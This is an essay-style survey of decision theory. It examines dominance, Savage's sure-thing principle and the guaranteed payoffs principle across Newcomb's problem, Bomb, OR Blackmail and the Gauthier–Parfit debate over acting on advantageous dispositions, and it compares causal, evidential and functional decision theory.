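Act *a* dominates act *b* if *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *s*) in every state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) > *u*(*b*, *s*) in at least one. Spencer and Wells use a stricter definition, on which *a* has to do better in every state. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing on both definitions because it pays $1,000 more in each state.

Almost nobody accepts dominance for every way of dividing up the states. Spencer and Wells give the example of a moviegoer whose car is parked outside. A trustworthy extortionist offers to leave the windshield alone for $10 and promises to smash it otherwise. A new windshield costs $1,000.

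| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column, but the moviegoer should pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact. Two-boxers therefore appeal to *causal* dominance, which applies only when the agent knows they can't influence the states. It applies in Newcomb's problem, where the agent knows they can't influence what is in the box, but not to the moviegoer, who can influence whether the windshield is broken.

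If the agent is certain of state *k*, we can cross out every other column. Act *a* then dominates act *b* exactly when *u*(*a*, *k*) is greater than *u*(*b*, *k*). An agent who avoids dominated acts must therefore take the act with the highest utility in *k*, as the guaranteed payoffs principle requires.

In the complete table for Bomb, neither box dominates the other, because Left is $100 better if there is no bomb. Right dominates Left only after the agent deletes the no-bomb column. Someone could therefore accept dominance for complete tables and still reject the guaranteed payoffs principle, by refusing to delete columns for possibilities they know to be false.

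If the table contains only states that the agent still considers possible, dominance implies guaranteed payoffs. The converse fails because guaranteed payoffs doesn't apply while two states remain possible. EDT satisfies guaranteed payoffs but violates dominance in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends taking one box if the opaque box is closed and both if it is open.

Spencer and Wells use the gap differently. They take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they think an agent who knows what every option would yield should choose the best. But they also think causal dominance is false. In one of their cases, a firefighter on the way to a burning building calculates the expected value of entering through each of three doors and writes the results on a card. When she arrives, she finds that she has lost the card and has no time to repeat the calculation. She remembers that the middle door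 scored 9, and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0, but not which was which. Spencer and Wells say she should take the middle door, although the right-hand door scored 10.

This is a counterexample to maximizing causal expected value, and Spencer and Wells build counterexamples to causal dominance from similar cases. For example, the lost card might have shown that the right-hand door saves one more person than the middle door wherever the residents are. The right-hand door would then causally dominate the middle one, but the firefighter still couldn't tell the right-hand door from the useless door on the left. The guaranteed payoffs principle doesn't require her to gamble, because she isn't certain how many people each door would save.

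A causal decision theorist can reply that the firefighter's trouble is with her memory, and that decision theory is about agents without such limits. Spencer and Wells have another counterexample that answers this reply, because a perfectly competent reasoner can face it. It is the choice in Spencer's Room 2, which they call the Frustrater after its predictor.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a story that Pearl retells in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew that one candidate was going to win, and also if he knew that the other was. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

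The axiom in Savage's theory is different. It concerns four acts, whose outcomes depend on whether an event *E* occurs. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they have this form:

| | *E* occurs | *E* does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | X | Z |
| *g* | Y | Z |
| *f*′ | X | W |
| *g*′ | Y | W |

Under the axiom, an agent who finds *g* at least as good as *f* must also find *g*′ at least as good as *f*′. Acts *f* and *g* have the same outcome, Z, if *E* does not occur, so Z gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Replacing Z with W in both acts, which gives *f*′ and *g*′, should therefore not change the preference.

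The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates what this rules out with lotteries adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because Lottery 2 is certain to pay, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 because both are risky and Lottery 3 has the larger prize. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each choice pay the same amount. But people with these preferences don't violate guaranteed payoffs. If they knew which ticket would be drawn, they would take whichever lottery pays more for that ticket.

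Savage's axiom restricts the preferences an agent has at one time and doesn't mention learning. The businessman's reasoning compares what he should do now with what he would do after finding something out, and this informal version is the one that matters for Newcomb's problem. Deriving it from the axiom requires assuming that an agent who learns *E* will from then on rank acts only by their outcomes if *E* is true. Ordinary CDT and EDT agents do this, but UDT agents don't, because they evaluate policies by the prior whatever they have observed.

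Deriving the guaranteed payoffs principle from Savage's theory requires the same assumption. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which is how the theory represents certainty that the event won't happen. If every state except *k* is null, differences between acts in the other states don't affect the agent's preferences. A further axiom requires the agent to rank acts given *k* in the same order as their outcomes in *k*. The agent must then prefer the act with the best outcome in *k*.

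But this proves only that an agent whose *current* preferences satisfy the axioms, and treat every other state as null, will obey guaranteed payoffs. A functional decision theorist facing Bomb can define the acts as policies and the states as the predictor being right or wrong. Neither state is null under the prior, so the theorist can satisfy the axioms and still take the Left box.

### From guaranteed payoffs to two-boxing

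The informal sure-thing principle turns guaranteed payoffs into an argument about the closed box. Suppose that the predictor has made the forecast and left, and that a reliable informant could tell the agent what is in the box. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The box is either full or empty.
2. If the agent learned that it was full, they would be certain of getting $1,001,000 from both boxes and $1,000,000 from one. By guaranteed payoffs, they should take both.
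3. If the agent learned that it was empty, they would be certain of getting $1,000 from both boxes and nothing from one. By guaranteed payoffs, they should take both.
4. The agent should therefore take both boxes whichever they learned. By the sure-thing principle, they should take both without being told.

The argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or the agent's probability that the box is full. If it works, nobody can accept both premises and take one box.

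| | Guaranteed payoffs | Informal sure-thing principle | Closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps it | Keeps it for states the act doesn't influence | Both boxes |
| EDT | Keeps it | Limits it to states that are probabilistically independent of the act | One box |
| FDT | Gives it up | Can keep it here, since steps 2 and 3 do not both hold | One box |

The sure-thing principle needs some restriction on any view. The moviegoer would refuse to pay if told that the windshield would be intact, or if told that it would be broken, but should still pay when they don't know which. *The Sure Thing* (2021) points out that people accept the principle almost immediately, but that it is not a truth of logic and can fail.

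Causal decision theory (CDT) restricts the dominance principle to states that the act doesn't influence, because its formula for causal value multiplies each act's utilities by the same probabilities, *P*(*s*). If one act has the higher utility in every state, it must therefore have the higher total. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so the restriction leaves the argument for two-boxing intact, but people who follow that argument usually end up much poorer than one-boxers.

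EDT weights the outcome in each state by *P*(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given the act, which can differ from one act to another. An act can therefore do better in every state and still have the lower expected value, because the worse state is more probable given that act. If the probabilities of the states are the same for every act, this can't happen, and EDT agrees with the sure-thing principle.

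*The Sure Thing* connects the principle's failures with Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds within every group and reverses when one combines the groups. Newcomb's problem has this structure. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 99 of each:

| | Found the box full | Found the box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $0 | $990,000 |
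| Two-boxers | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Two-boxers did better both among people with full boxes and among people with empty boxes, but one-boxers did far better overall. A similar table for the extortionist's customers would have the same pattern, and everyone agrees that the overall average is the right guide in that case, because paying puts people in the better group. A causal decision theorist says that one-boxing doesn't put anyone in the better group, so the right guide is the comparison within each column. An evidential decision theorist still uses the overall average, because one-boxing is good evidence of being in the better group.

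### The price of not looking

The drawback of EDT's response is that agents who follow EDT will pay not to see what is in the large box. Yudkowsky and Soares press this objection in their argument from the value of information. How much these agents will pay depends on when they get the offer and on what the predictor forecasts.

Suppose that the agent chooses between a closed box and an open one before the predictor makes a forecast. The predictor knows which version the agent has chosen and is right 99% of the time in either. If the box is open, the forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing it full. Followers of the three theories then expect:

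| | Closed box | Open box | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | Nothing, for either |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 to keep it closed |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 to have it open |

The $979,000 is the difference between EDT's two figures. Someone who follows FDT gains an average of $10 from an open box because when it is empty, which happens one time in a hundred, they can see this and take the $1,000.

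More generally, if the predictor is right with probability *r*, an agent who follows EDT will pay up to $2,000,000 · *r* − $1,001,000 to avoid looking. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* gives a figure of $998,999. That fits a predictor who is almost never wrong, since the limit is $999,000 when *r* is 1, and paying a dollar less than that leaves the agent slightly better off than looking.

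The offer can also come after the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, when looking can't change its contents. An agent who follows EDT will still pay $979,000 to avoid looking if the predictor accounted for any peeking when forecasting their final choice. Looking would lead them to take both boxes, so deciding to look is evidence that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty.

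If the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do *without* looking, the aversion disappears. The agent is confident that they would have taken one box, so the box is probably full whether or not they look. Looking and then taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. An agent who follows EDT will therefore pay up to $1,000 to look.

An evidential decision theorist can defend the payment as prudent. They know that if they look, they will take both boxes, and that people who do this rarely find the million, so they pay not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the agent could get the same benefit without paying, by looking at the full box and leaving the $1,000 behind. But the guaranteed payoffs principle forbids leaving the $1,000, so a one-boxer who accepts the principle has to pay to avoid looking.

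Under FDT, step 2 of the derivation is false, so the conclusion does not follow. If the predictor forecast what the agent would do on learning that the box was full, an agent who learns that it is full should leave the $1,000, for the same reason as in the transparent problem. The drawback is that the agent knowingly takes the smaller sum, and in Bomb knowingly takes the box that will kill them.

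FDT does not always preserve the sure-thing principle. Suppose again that the predictor forecast only what the agent would do without information, and that a friend then tells the agent what is in the box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent's response to the friend's news is a separate output from the response to having no news, and the predictor modelled only the latter. An agent who follows FDT should therefore take both boxes whether the friend says the box is full or empty, but only one if the friend says nothing. Like a follower of EDT, they obey guaranteed payoffs in this version but violate the informal sure-thing principle.

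### Whether dominance is neutral

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reply to arguments from dominance. Whether one act dominates another depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and decision theories give different answers to that question. An agent using CDT imagines the act changing while the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, the dominance argument for two-boxing only restates CDT's way of comparing acts.

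Yudkowsky and Soares propose an alternative definition of dominance that suits FDT. Act *a* dominates act *b* if changing the output of the agent's procedure from *b* to *a* is sometimes better and never worse, holding fixed how everything else depends on that output. Followers of FDT never choose an act that another act dominates in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares also define a version for EDT, in which *a* dominates *b* if E(*V* | *a*) is greater than E(*V* | *b*). They conclude that every expected utility theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be used to decide between the theories. They think it is better to compare how much utility each theory's followers tend to get.

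The version of dominance proposed for evidential decision theory compares two averages, so it isn't really dominance, which was meant to compare acts state by state without averages. An evidential decision theorist could do better by requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the act.

FDT's version of dominance allows a comparison by states if the states are whether the predictor is right or wrong. But it supports one-boxing less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They say that switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off if we hold fixed how the forecast depends on the choice. That is true if the predictor is right, since the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of nothing by switching. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, neither act dominates the other in FDT's sense. One-boxing has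 the higher expected utility, but it dominates only if the predictor is infallible.

Still, their main point against the two-boxer seems correct. Someone who takes one box because they think the contents depend, in the relevant sense, on their choice will not be persuaded by a comparison that assumes the contents stay the same. The dominance argument spells out what CDT's supporters believe but gives their opponents no independent reason to agree.

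Guaranteed payoffs is harder to dismiss in this way. CDT and EDT differ about dominance in the closed-box problem because they differ about what the agent should suppose when imagining acting otherwise. Once the agent can see that the box is full, under both theories they should suppose that it stays full. EDT therefore obeys guaranteed payoffs without using CDT's counterfactuals, except for acts of probability zero, so the principle isn't a restatement of those counterfactuals. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thus doesn't have to side with CDT against EDT to object that FDT can recommend an option that is certain to have lower utility than another.

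Yudkowsky and Soares could extend their claim to cover this case. By FDT's standard, an agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box hasn't done worse, because if the agent had taken the $1,000, the box would probably have been empty. Guaranteed payoffs assumes that agents should compare acts while holding fixed what they have seen, and FDT rejects this assumption.

But the original claim was about what changes along with an act, whereas the extended claim is about whether an agent should set aside something they know. The classification by MacDermott and colleagues shows that these are separate questions. In it, updateless EDT violates guaranteed payoffs without using FDT's counterfactuals, while updateful FDT uses those counterfactuals but still recommends taking both boxes when both are visibly full. A functional decision theorist can fairly say that guaranteed payoffs isn't neutral between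 updating and not updating. But to defend violating it, they have to explain why an agent looking at a full box should consider how things would have gone if it had been empty. Pointing out that each theory has its own notion of dominance doesn't explain this.

### A trilemma

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* sets out to defend FDT by showing that its rivals also have to give up something attractive. The essay considers three principles, each of which one of the theories violates:

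| Principle | What it requires | Theory that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise Dominance | If you would prefer B to A on learning which of several states obtains, whichever it was, and your act doesn't influence the state, prefer B now | EDT |
| Guarantee Principle | Prefer a choice that lets you secure a good outcome to one that forces a worse outcome on you | CDT |
| Causal/Evidential Dominance | If A is certain to bring one outcome and B is certain to bring a better one, prefer B | FDT |

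Statewise Dominance is the informal sure-thing principle with CDT's restriction, except that it allows ties in some states if B is better in at least one. The Guarantee Principle comes from Spencer's argument about the two rooms. Causal/Evidential Dominance is very close to the guaranteed payoffs principle. It requires the agent to be certain of each act's outcome, both conditional on the act and on the supposition that they bring it about, so it doesn't apply when the box is closed and the predictor is infallible.

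The essay argues that no agent with transitive and continuous preferences can satisfy all three principles. Continuity means that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The proof generalizes Spencer's two-room case. A satisfactory prize replaces the $40 envelope, and one box holds a great prize and the other a terrible one. If the predictor expects the agent to take the satisfactory prize, it tosses a coin to decide which box gets the great prize. The agent prefers an even gamble between the great and terrible prizes to getting the satisfactory prize for certain.

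Statewise Dominance then leads the agent to take a risky box, since at least one of them has an even chance or better of containing the great prize. The other room offers a mediocre prize, worse than the satisfactory one but better than the terrible one. If the predictor is accurate enough, continuity implies that the agent will choose that room, which violates the Guarantee Principle. (The essay seems to get the condition on the predictor's accuracy backwards, as a commenter noticed, but the argument works once it is corrected.)

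For readers who find Bomb decisive against FDT, the essay specifies the prizes. The mediocre prize is burning to death, the terrible one is a year of torment followed by death, the great one is a very long and blissful life, and the satisfactory one is a cookie. A follower of CDT will always choose to burn to death when they could have walked into the next room and eaten a cookie, while a follower of FDT in Bomb almost never encounters a bomb.

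Besides the complaint about paying for ignorance, the essay uses a case called OR Blackmail to argue against EDT. You think it 50% likely that your house has termites, which would cost you $100,000. An extremely accurate predictor sends you an email stating that either you have termites or you would pay $1,000 in response to the email, or both. The predictor sends the email only when this is true. If you refuse to pay, you almost certainly have termites, so the expected value of refusing under EDT is about −$100,000. If you pay, the email is no evidence about termites, so the expected value of paying is −$50,000 − $1,000 = −$51,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

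Paying has no effect on the termites. You would keep the $1,000 whether you learned that you had them or that you didn't, so Statewise Dominance requires refusing. This case is more damaging to EDT than Newcomb's problem is, because EDT's followers can't argue that they end up richer. People who would pay get the email every time and lose $51,000 on average, while people who would refuse lose $50,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, XOR Blackmail, in which the predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of the two claims is true. EDT recommends paying there too, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

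The essay concludes that Causal/Evidential Dominance is the principle to reject, but notes that this doesn't commit anyone to FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier held that it is rational to abandon a commitment if following it would leave you worse off than never having made one. On that view, you should leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem, since people without the commitment rarely see the million, but take Right in Bomb.

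The argument threatens guaranteed payoffs less than it seems to. The proof uses Causal/Evidential Dominance only to show that a guaranteed mediocre prize is better than a guaranteed terrible one and worse than a guaranteed great one. A functional decision theorist would agree with those comparisons, since nobody is predicting how the agent responds to an observation. The conflict is between Statewise Dominance and the Guarantee Principle, and giving up guaranteed payoffs in cases like Bomb does not resolve it.

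FDT satisfies the Guarantee Principle in the Frustrater because its followers take the satisfactory prize. But they do so even though they think each risky box has an even chance of containing the great prize, and would prefer an ordinary coin toss between the great and terrible prizes to the satisfactory one. If they would take the great prize on learning where it was, they also violate Statewise Dominance. So FDT seems to give up two of the three principles.

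So someone could reject Statewise Dominance and keep the other two. The essay says EDT is the only well-motivated view of this kind, though it allows that its objections to EDT might not work against every such view. Spencer and Wells appear to hold another such view. They would take the $40 envelope in the Frustrater, which satisfies the Guarantee Principle, and they accept that an agent who knows what each option would yield should choose the best. They also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether the large box is open or closed, so they would have no reason to pay for a blindfold. Since they know that refusing the blackmailer leaves them $1,000 better off, with or without termites, their reasoning seems to support refusing.

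## Whether an act can be irrational when the disposition behind it is rational

A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) can point out that people disposed to take Left in Bomb almost always save $100. A critic can agree and still hold that someone who sees the bomb and takes Left is making a terrible mistake. The moral philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit argued over the same question in the 1980s and 1990s, before FDT existed. Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition that is advantageous to have, even when the agent knows the act will make their life go worse. Parfit replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Anyone who accepts the guaranteed payoffs principle has to agree with Parfit, because under the principle only the payoffs of the acts matter, however the agent came to be inclined towards one of them.

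### Promises that the other side can see through

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Your crops will be ready to harvest next week and your neighbour's a week later. You would both do better harvesting together than alone. Your neighbour would help you next week if they expected you to return the help. But by the time their crops are ready, you will already have had their help. You are selling the farm and retiring to Florida, and you don't care what happens to your neighbour. Returning the help would take effort and gain you nothing. Your neighbour can work this out, so you each harvest alone.

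You can't solve this by lying, because Gauthier supposes that you are a poor deceiver and your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Nor can you give a sincere assurance if you know it will be rational to break it. Gauthier blames the standard account of rational choice, which tells you to choose each act by its consequences. He argues that if your aim is for your life to go as well as possible, and choosing this way makes it go worse, then your aim doesn't support choosing this way. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it does the most for the agent's aim, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

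Gauthier draws the same conclusion about a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar who is very good at reading intentions will put $1,000,000 in your account at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning the money is either in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. If you check your balance and find the million, the guaranteed payoffs principle requires you not to drink the toxin. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

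To persuade doubters, Gauthier imagines that the scholar would accept a physical guarantee. You could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would bring the same money without the unpleasant night, so Gauthier thinks it can't be less rational.

But someone who has only made up their mind still has a choice to make in the morning, unlike someone strapped to a couch. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that the reason for forming the intention doesn't carry over to the act. Forming the intention earns the million whether or not the agent drinks. Levy also considers whether the intention is a promise to oneself. Even if it is, the agent made the promise only to serve their own interests, which now give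 them a reason to avoid a day of pain.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar case. In Parfit's original version, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the traveller can't fake a promise to pay because he is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, shows that the farmer's problem, like the hitchhiker's, has the structure of the transparent Newcomb problem. The farmer has already received a large benefit because someone expected them to give up a small one, and must now decide whether to give it up. Greene also corrects the usual account of transparency, arguing that what matters is whether the driver can reliably predict if the hitchhiker will pay. Parfit explained transparency as having beliefs that others can detect, and Gauthier as having detectable dispositions, but the driver cares about these only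 as evidence of whether the hitchhiker will pay. A hitchhiker who sincerely believes that they will pay may still change their mind on the way home.

Gauthier and Parfit agree that it is better to be someone who would pay, but they disagree about whether such a person acts rationally by paying after getting home.

### Your Fatal Threat

Promises are a favourable example for Gauthier, since most people think they should keep their promises anyway. Parfit therefore tested Gauthier's view on threats, using a case he calls Your Fatal Threat in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a paper he completed in 1994.

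You and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You have made yourself someone who always carries out threats, and you plan to make me your slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. My only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, since you will then see that threatening me is pointless. I make this change, rightly expecting it to be best for me. But by bad luck, you have a momentary lapse and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I know that if I ignore the threat, you will kill us both.

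Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational for me to keep the coconut. On Gauthier's view at the time, it was rational, because I had good reason to acquire the disposition I would be acting on. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier answered, "We are unmoved," and accepted this conclusion.

Here I know much the same things as the agent in Bomb. One option brings certain death and the other a small loss. Dying will deter nobody and gain nothing. In each case, the disposition that leads to death looked worth the risk beforehand, but the agent was unlucky, because you lapsed here and the predictor erred in Bomb. The guaranteed payoffs principle requires me to hand over the coconut, just as it requires the agent in Bomb to take Right.

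My disposition to ignore threats also differs from a disposition to take Left in Bomb. Mine works by ordinary cause and effect, because you notice it and leave me alone, so a causal decision theorist can approve of my acquiring it. FDT recommends Left even to an agent who has never set out to acquire a disposition or made a resolution. My disposition may also have given me years of freedom before it kills me, whereas a person who is disposed to take Left and finds a bomb there has gained nothing from the disposition. This last difference matters for Gauthier's later view.

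### Gauthier's retreat

In 1984, Gauthier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence. He argued that a government should sincerely intend to retaliate if forming that intention makes an attack sufficiently less likely. If the attack comes anyway, he held that the government should retaliate, although this would achieve nothing except more deaths. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) sums up the theory in two rules. Forming an intention is rational if doing so maximizes expected utility, and carrying it out is rational if forming it was. MacIntosh reports that some people took the verdict on retaliation to be a reductio of the whole theory, including its attractive verdict on promises.

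By 1994, Gauthier had come to think that threats differ from assurances, and he explained the difference with another story about farms. You and your neighbour share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. Now your neighbour proposes to stop, knowing that you need the lane and will maintain it alone if you have to. You could threaten to let it fall into disrepair. You never have to carry out the threat if it works, but if it fails, carrying it out leaves you without a usable lane. That is worse for you than maintaining the lane alone, which you would have done if you had never made the threat.

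Unlike a threat, an assurance has to be honoured only after it has worked, and honouring it still leaves you better off than if you had never given it. Gauthier therefore continued to hold that it is rational to honour such assurances, but gave up the view that it is rational to carry out a failed threat.

This gives a rule that lies between guaranteed payoffs and Gauthier's earlier view. Suppose keeping a commitment would now leave you worse off than breaking it. You should still keep it if your life will then go better than if you had never committed yourself to anything, and break it if keeping it would make your life go worse than that. Under guaranteed payoffs, this comparison is irrelevant, and you should always break a commitment when you are certain that breaking it is better. On Gauthier's earlier view, you should keep any commitment that had the best prospects when you made it,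 however badly it has turned out.

For the hitchhiker who has arrived home, *K* is a loss of $1,000 and *N* is being left in the desert, which is as bad as losing $1,000,000, so they should pay. In Bomb, *K* is burning to death. Someone with no commitment to taking Left would have taken Right, so *N* is a loss of $100, and the agent should take Right. Gauthier discusses neither case in the 1994 paper, so both verdicts are inferences from his rule. The hitchhiker verdict is fairly safe because the case has the same structure as the harvest.

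| | Guaranteed payoffs | Gauthier's earlier view | Gauthier's 1994 rule | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, after receiving help | Don't help | Help | Help | Help |
| Hitchhiker, once home | Keep the money | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Your Fatal Threat | Give up the coconut | Refuse | Give up the coconut | Refuse, if such lapses are rare enough |
| Bomb | Right | Left | Right | Left |

The 1994 rule gives the answers that many people want, but it can prevent you from making an agreement that would raise your expected payoff, as Gauthier shows with a riskier harvest. Suppose that you end up at level 5 if your neighbour doesn't help you. If you help each other, you have an 80% chance of ending up at 8 and a 20% chance of ending up at 0. Your expected level is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so you would like to be able to promise your help. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise leaves you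 at 0, which is worse than 5, so under the rule you should break it. You can therefore sincerely promise help only if things go well. Such a promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to your neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone, so they turn you down and you stay at 5.

Vaniver's coin bet works the same way. Paying after you lose the toss leaves you a dollar worse off than never having bet, so under Gauthier's rule you should back out, which makes the bet worthless to you. People who follow the rule can benefit from a commitment only if keeping it never leaves them worse off than if they hadn't made it.

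Gauthier tries to recover some of what this loses by turning to policies. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, but the firm compares the result with how it would have done without the policy, which may have earned it far more than it loses by retaliating. Threats can therefore be rational as part of a policy that is beneficial overall. Someone who makes a policy of taking bets like Vaniver's could also pay up after a loss, if their winnings more than covered it. Gauthier excludes only what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the policy has ever gained. He accepts that a rational agent will sometimes be unable to make a threat that would have saved them from serious misfortune.

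### Parfit's reply

Parfit answers a version of this rule by changing the island story. Suppose I know that I would have died some time ago if I hadn't started ignoring threats. My disposition has therefore made my life go better overall, even if I die today. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so if I hand over the coconut I will soon be free. Under this version of the rule, I should still refuse and be blown up, because my life has gone better than it would have without the disposition. Parfit sees no reason why I should act on a disposition that is about to kill me merely because it once saved me.

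Gauthier could restrict his claim further, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still in one's interests. That gives the right answer on the island, but Parfit points out that it no longer supports keeping the promises Gauthier wanted to defend. Trustworthiness benefits the hitchhiker while they are negotiating with the driver. Once they are home and can keep the money without anyone finding out, they would do better to stop being trustworthy for as long as it takes to drive away. The restricted claim therefore implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay, but if past benefits count, I may again be rationally required to die for the sake of a coconut.

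Parfit also uses an example he calls Schelling's Case to argue against the general idea that advantageous dispositions lead to rational acts. A robber threatens to start killing my children unless I open my safe. I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threatening me is now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, I beat my children because I love them and burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. These acts don't influence the robber, who has already seen me take the drug. But because they result from a state that benefits me, Gauthier has to call them rational, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

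This case is a weaker objection to FDT than to Gauthier's view. The robber gives up because of the drug. If my decision procedure had a different output, the robber would still leave and the manuscripts would survive, so burning them is a pure loss under FDT. Under FDT, a costly act is rational only if something good depends on the agent being disposed to perform that very act in that situation. Taking Left in Bomb meets this condition, as does refusing the fatal threat.

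### Acts, agents and procedures

MacAskill's account in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is close to Parfit's. It relies on a distinction that moral philosophers draw between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent's king, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than if you think only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people do more good by following simple rules about honesty and kindness than by trying to calculate.

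CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue for FDT as a decision procedure, since they stress how well its followers do, and that they then call an act right if it conforms to that procedure. He compares this with rule-consequentialism, which says that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences, even if another act would have better consequences.

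MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global CDT, applies one test directly to acts, characters, rules and decision procedures. The right one of each is the one that would cause the best expected outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may then be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one, for instance because other people can tell who is cooperative and seek them out. MacAskill says similar things about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" for such behaviour because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas on his view the disposition is rational and only the act is irrational.

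He adds that no decision procedure is best everywhere. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, a parent would hope their child followed some other theory. No human can constantly carry out the calculations that any of the theories require, so the best procedure for a person will consist largely of rough rules. MacAskill similarly treats what to program into an AI as a further question. He expects the answer to be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on particular facts about the world and on the computing resources available.

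Demski, replying to a draft of the essay, thinks these distinctions leave the argument for FDT intact. If we can evaluate anything by its effects, we can evaluate the output an algorithm gives for a particular input. For the input "there is a bomb in Left", the best output is "Left", since an algorithm that gives this output does better in problems like Bomb. Demski argues that global versions of both CDT and EDT imply this. MacAskill could accept it and add one more item to his list, so that the best output is "Left" and the best act is to take Right. But the agent's act is the output of their algorithm on this occasion, and it is awkward to tell someone that the best output is "Left" and that they should not produce it. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts.

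The awkwardness comes from changing what we hold fixed. When we evaluate the output, we let the predictor's simulation change with it, but when we evaluate the act, we keep the bomb where it is. Dividing the question into levels doesn't settle which comparison someone facing the two boxes should act on. Philosophers also still debate the point outside the FDT literature. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that it can be rational to act against one's present preferences, including some that start from the contrast between evaluating actions directly and evaluating ways of deliberating.

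### Precommitment and self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of FDT, and their argument from precommitment resembles his argument about the couch. Followers of CDT and EDT who knew they were about to face the transparent Newcomb problem would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as if you had. Followers of FDT always do what they would ideally have bound themselves to do, so they get the benefits of binding themselves without the foresight it takes or the money it may cost.

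Levy's objection to Gauthier applies here too. Binding yourself is rational because it causes the predictor to fill the box. If you haven't bound yourself and are looking at a full box, leaving the $1,000 has no such effect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, correctly, that predictable agents are the ones who get rich, but Parfit and MacAskill never denied that it is better to be such an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also judge a decision theory by whether it recommends its own use, which they expect the correct theory to do. CDT fails this test because, if agents can rewrite their own decision-making, it advises them to stop following CDT in future problems that involve predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT passes, at least when the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

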